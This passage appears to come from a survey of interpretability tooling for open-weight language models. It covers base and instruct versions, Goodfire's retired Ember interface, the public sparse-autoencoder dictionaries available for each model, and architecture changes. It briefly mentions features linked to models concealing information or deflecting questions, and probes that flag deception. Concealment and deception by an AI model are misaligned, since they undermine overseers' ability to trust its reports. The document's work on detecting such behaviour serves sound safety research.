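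Some studies use the instruct model as the starting point. *When are concealment features learned* compares Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which it calls the "base", with three copies from successive stages of further training. It follows four of the 43 SAE features that an earlier analysis of 3,573 pairs of answers had found to be consistently more active when a model concealed something than when it confessed. It describes feature 33404 as absent in the base model, meaning that the feature was missing before the further training, not that it was missing before Meta's instruction training.

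The distinction may not matter much for that feature, but it matters more for feature 6725, which is associated with stock descriptions the model gives of itself to deflect a question. Meta's instruction training could easily have produced this feature, but testing that would require the version of the model from before the training.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduces two reasoning models, but OpenAI published no base version of either. Researchers outside OpenAI therefore cannot take a backtracking direction from the base model and use it to steer the reasoning model, as Ward and colleagues did with Llama, or build a hybrid of the two. In August 2025 the researcher Jack Morris fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on web text until it continued passages as a base model would. His version is useful for studying what knowledge the model retains, but nobody outside OpenAI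 can say how closely it resembles the base model that OpenAI started from.

Larger models sometimes come with more versions. AIwire's *China's Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025) lists a base and an instruct version, and DeepSeek published the base model of R1. Researchers can therefore compare Kimi K2 before and after instruction training, which they cannot do with the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, if they can get the hardware for a model 50 times as large.

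### What ended with Ember

Goodfire launched Ember, an interface for running Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B with its SAEs, on 23 December 2024. Its early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and two AI safety companies, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. In February 2026 Goodfire announced in a notice on its old posts that the SAE interface and API "have been deprecated".

The SAE weights are still available, but experiments that ran through Ember are harder to repeat. Berg and colleagues used Ember to study models' claims to be conscious. They picked features by their labels and set strengths between −0.6 and 0.6 in Ember's own units, with ten random seeds per setting. To repeat the study with the downloaded SAE, a researcher would have to find the same features and work out the length of the vector that Ember added at a strength of 0.6.

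The researcher could calibrate the scale against Goodfire's pirate demonstration, which used the same interface. They could turn up the pirate feature in a local copy of Llama, find the vector length at which the style suddenly changes, and treat that length as a strength of about 0.5. This is better than adjusting the scale until the published results reappear, which would be circular. The calibration would still be rough, and it assumes that Ember scaled all features in the same way.

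Labels are another problem, because users got them through Ember. Neuronpedia has since generated new labels for the 70B SAE, but these may not match the old ones, and its list of releases does not include Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of Ember's demonstrations used the 8B model. In one, Goodfire classified the sentiment of financial text with 75 per cent accuracy from three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". Anyone rebuilding this classifier would first have to relabel the features, and about 30 per cent of the features are missing from the public version.

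Neuronpedia began hosting Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE in November 2025 and added steering on 22 November, so most users had a replacement before the notice appeared. Neuronpedia depends on donors, including Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, and could close too. But its code is open source and its labels and example passages can be downloaded, so another group could take over. Goodfire now sells a platform called Silico, which costs enterprise customers 1,000 dollars per seat per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

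Researchers can avoid most of these problems by reporting each feature's number, the length of the vector added and the exact version of the weights.

### Which current models have public dictionaries?

Each new generation of models needs its own dictionaries. The table shows the situation in late November 2026, based mainly on Neuronpedia's list of models and releases.

| Model | Public dictionary |
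|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None on Neuronpedia, although the site lists the model |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6 | None on Neuronpedia |
| Mistral Large 4 | None on Neuronpedia |
| Llama 4 | None on Neuronpedia |
| gpt-oss-120b | None known |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Yes, trained only on programming text |
| Qwen3.5, 2B to 35B | Yes, from Alibaba and others |
| Gemma 4 | Yes, by the researcher David Chanin |
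| Olmo 3 7B and 32B | Yes |

Neuronpedia lacks the dictionaries for Qwen3.8 27B and Goodfire's two for DeepSeek R1, so it may be missing others. It is still fairly clear that small models get dictionaries quickly, often from individuals. kroonen-ai's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* announces an SAE with 16,384 features under Apache 2.0. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* presents another, trained on 200 million tokens, and reports that kroonen-ai's was trained on 50 million.

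The delay between a model's release and its first dictionary varies a lot. A hackathon produced one for gpt-oss-20b within days of the model's release in August 2025. Dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1 each took about three months to appear, and Google DeepMind's suite for Gemma 3 took nine. None of these delays is long compared with the time a research project takes. For the largest current models, the problem is that nobody seems to have published a dictionary.

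The obstacle is probably that few groups have both the hardware and a reason to give the result away, rather than any technical difficulty. Neuronpedia's software already runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Goodfire collected activations from Kimi K2, a model more than three times as large, in a single night.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Interpretability researchers who rely on public dictionaries are much further behind, because the largest model with a widely used dictionary is still Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024.

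### One name, two sets of weights

Developers also replace models with new versions that have nearly the same name. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash. According to noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, it has the same architecture and size as the April preview, and the whole improvement comes from redoing the training that follows pretraining. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests a model on command-line tasks, rose from 61.8 to 82.7, according to the hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the model card, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

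A finding about "DeepSeek V4 Flash" therefore needs a version date. A probe trained on the April version might still work on the July version, just as dictionaries often transfer between base and chat models, but researchers would have to test this.

If both versions started from the same pretrained weights, researchers could study what changed inside the model when its score rose by 21 points, either by subtracting one version's activations from the other's or by training a crosscoder on both. Hardly any other public pair of this size isolates the effect of later training so well. The comparison would require a saved copy of the April weights.

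### When the architecture changes

The standard tools assume a model built roughly like Llama. Most mixture-of-experts models still have a single residual stream, but V4 Flash has four parallel ones, according to the configuration that EasyDeL gives for a converted copy. Each has 4,096 numbers per token, so a researcher has to decide what "the activation" is. An SAE on all four together would have an input of 16,384 numbers. With an expansion factor of 8, its two matrices would have

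2 × (8 × 16,384) × 16,384 ≈ 4.3 billion weights

which is 16 times as many as for a single stream. Four separate SAEs would be much smaller, but they could split one concept into four features.

Attention has changed too. V4 Flash uses different kinds of attention in different layers, and some of them compress earlier text before attending to it. This makes it harder to tell which earlier token a head is attending to, which attribution graphs need to show. In Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, only every fourth layer has ordinary full attention. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a fix to Neuronpedia's tool for browsing attention heads, which had numbered those layers wrongly. Anyone who used the tool to look up a head in those layers before July 2026 may have been reading about the wrong layer.

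### Do findings about Llama 3 still apply?

Many researchers still use models from 2024 or earlier. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (July 2026) steers Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B towards emotions such as fear. *From Black Box to Controller* (October 2026) uses Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

Hardware is one reason researchers keep using older models. *A Coin Flip Per Token* lists eight Nvidia L4 and T4 graphics cards, which have 24 and 16 GB of memory. Eight of the larger type would hold 192 GB, but V4 Flash needs about 570 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Existing tools are another reason. Researchers choose Llama because it has dictionaries, and new methods then appear for Llama first. The Assistant Axis and the natural language autoencoders both came out in 2026 with public versions for Llama 3.3 70B, which was more than a year old by then.

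This work is most reliable for its methods and for broad claims about what models represent. Lin and Chanin provide Jacobian lenses for 36 models, and their demonstration runs on Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen. In their example, Qwen answers a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens shows "spiders", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Vetter and colleagues found features that cause misaligned answers in Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A result that appears in model families from several companies will probably hold in the next generation.

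Specific mechanisms transfer less reliably between models. Llama and GPT-J both represent numbers as a helix but seem to add them differently, and attention heads that handle dates in Gemma 2 2B have no counterpart in the Qwen and Llama models that researchers checked. Model size also matters. Lin and Chanin found that a natural language autoencoder for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model worked for simple concepts, but they could not reproduce the rhyme planning that Anthropic had seen in Claude. The small model may lack the behaviour, or its small autoencoder may fail to describe it.

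Training methods have also changed since Llama 3, which predates the wave of open reasoning models. Goodfire found two steering problems in R1 that it had not seen in any earlier model, so testing steering only on Llama would not have revealed them. It is therefore sensible to retest a Llama finding, such as a probe that flags deception, before relying on it in a current model. The *vLLM-Lens* tests showed that testing probes is quick even on a trillion-parameter model.
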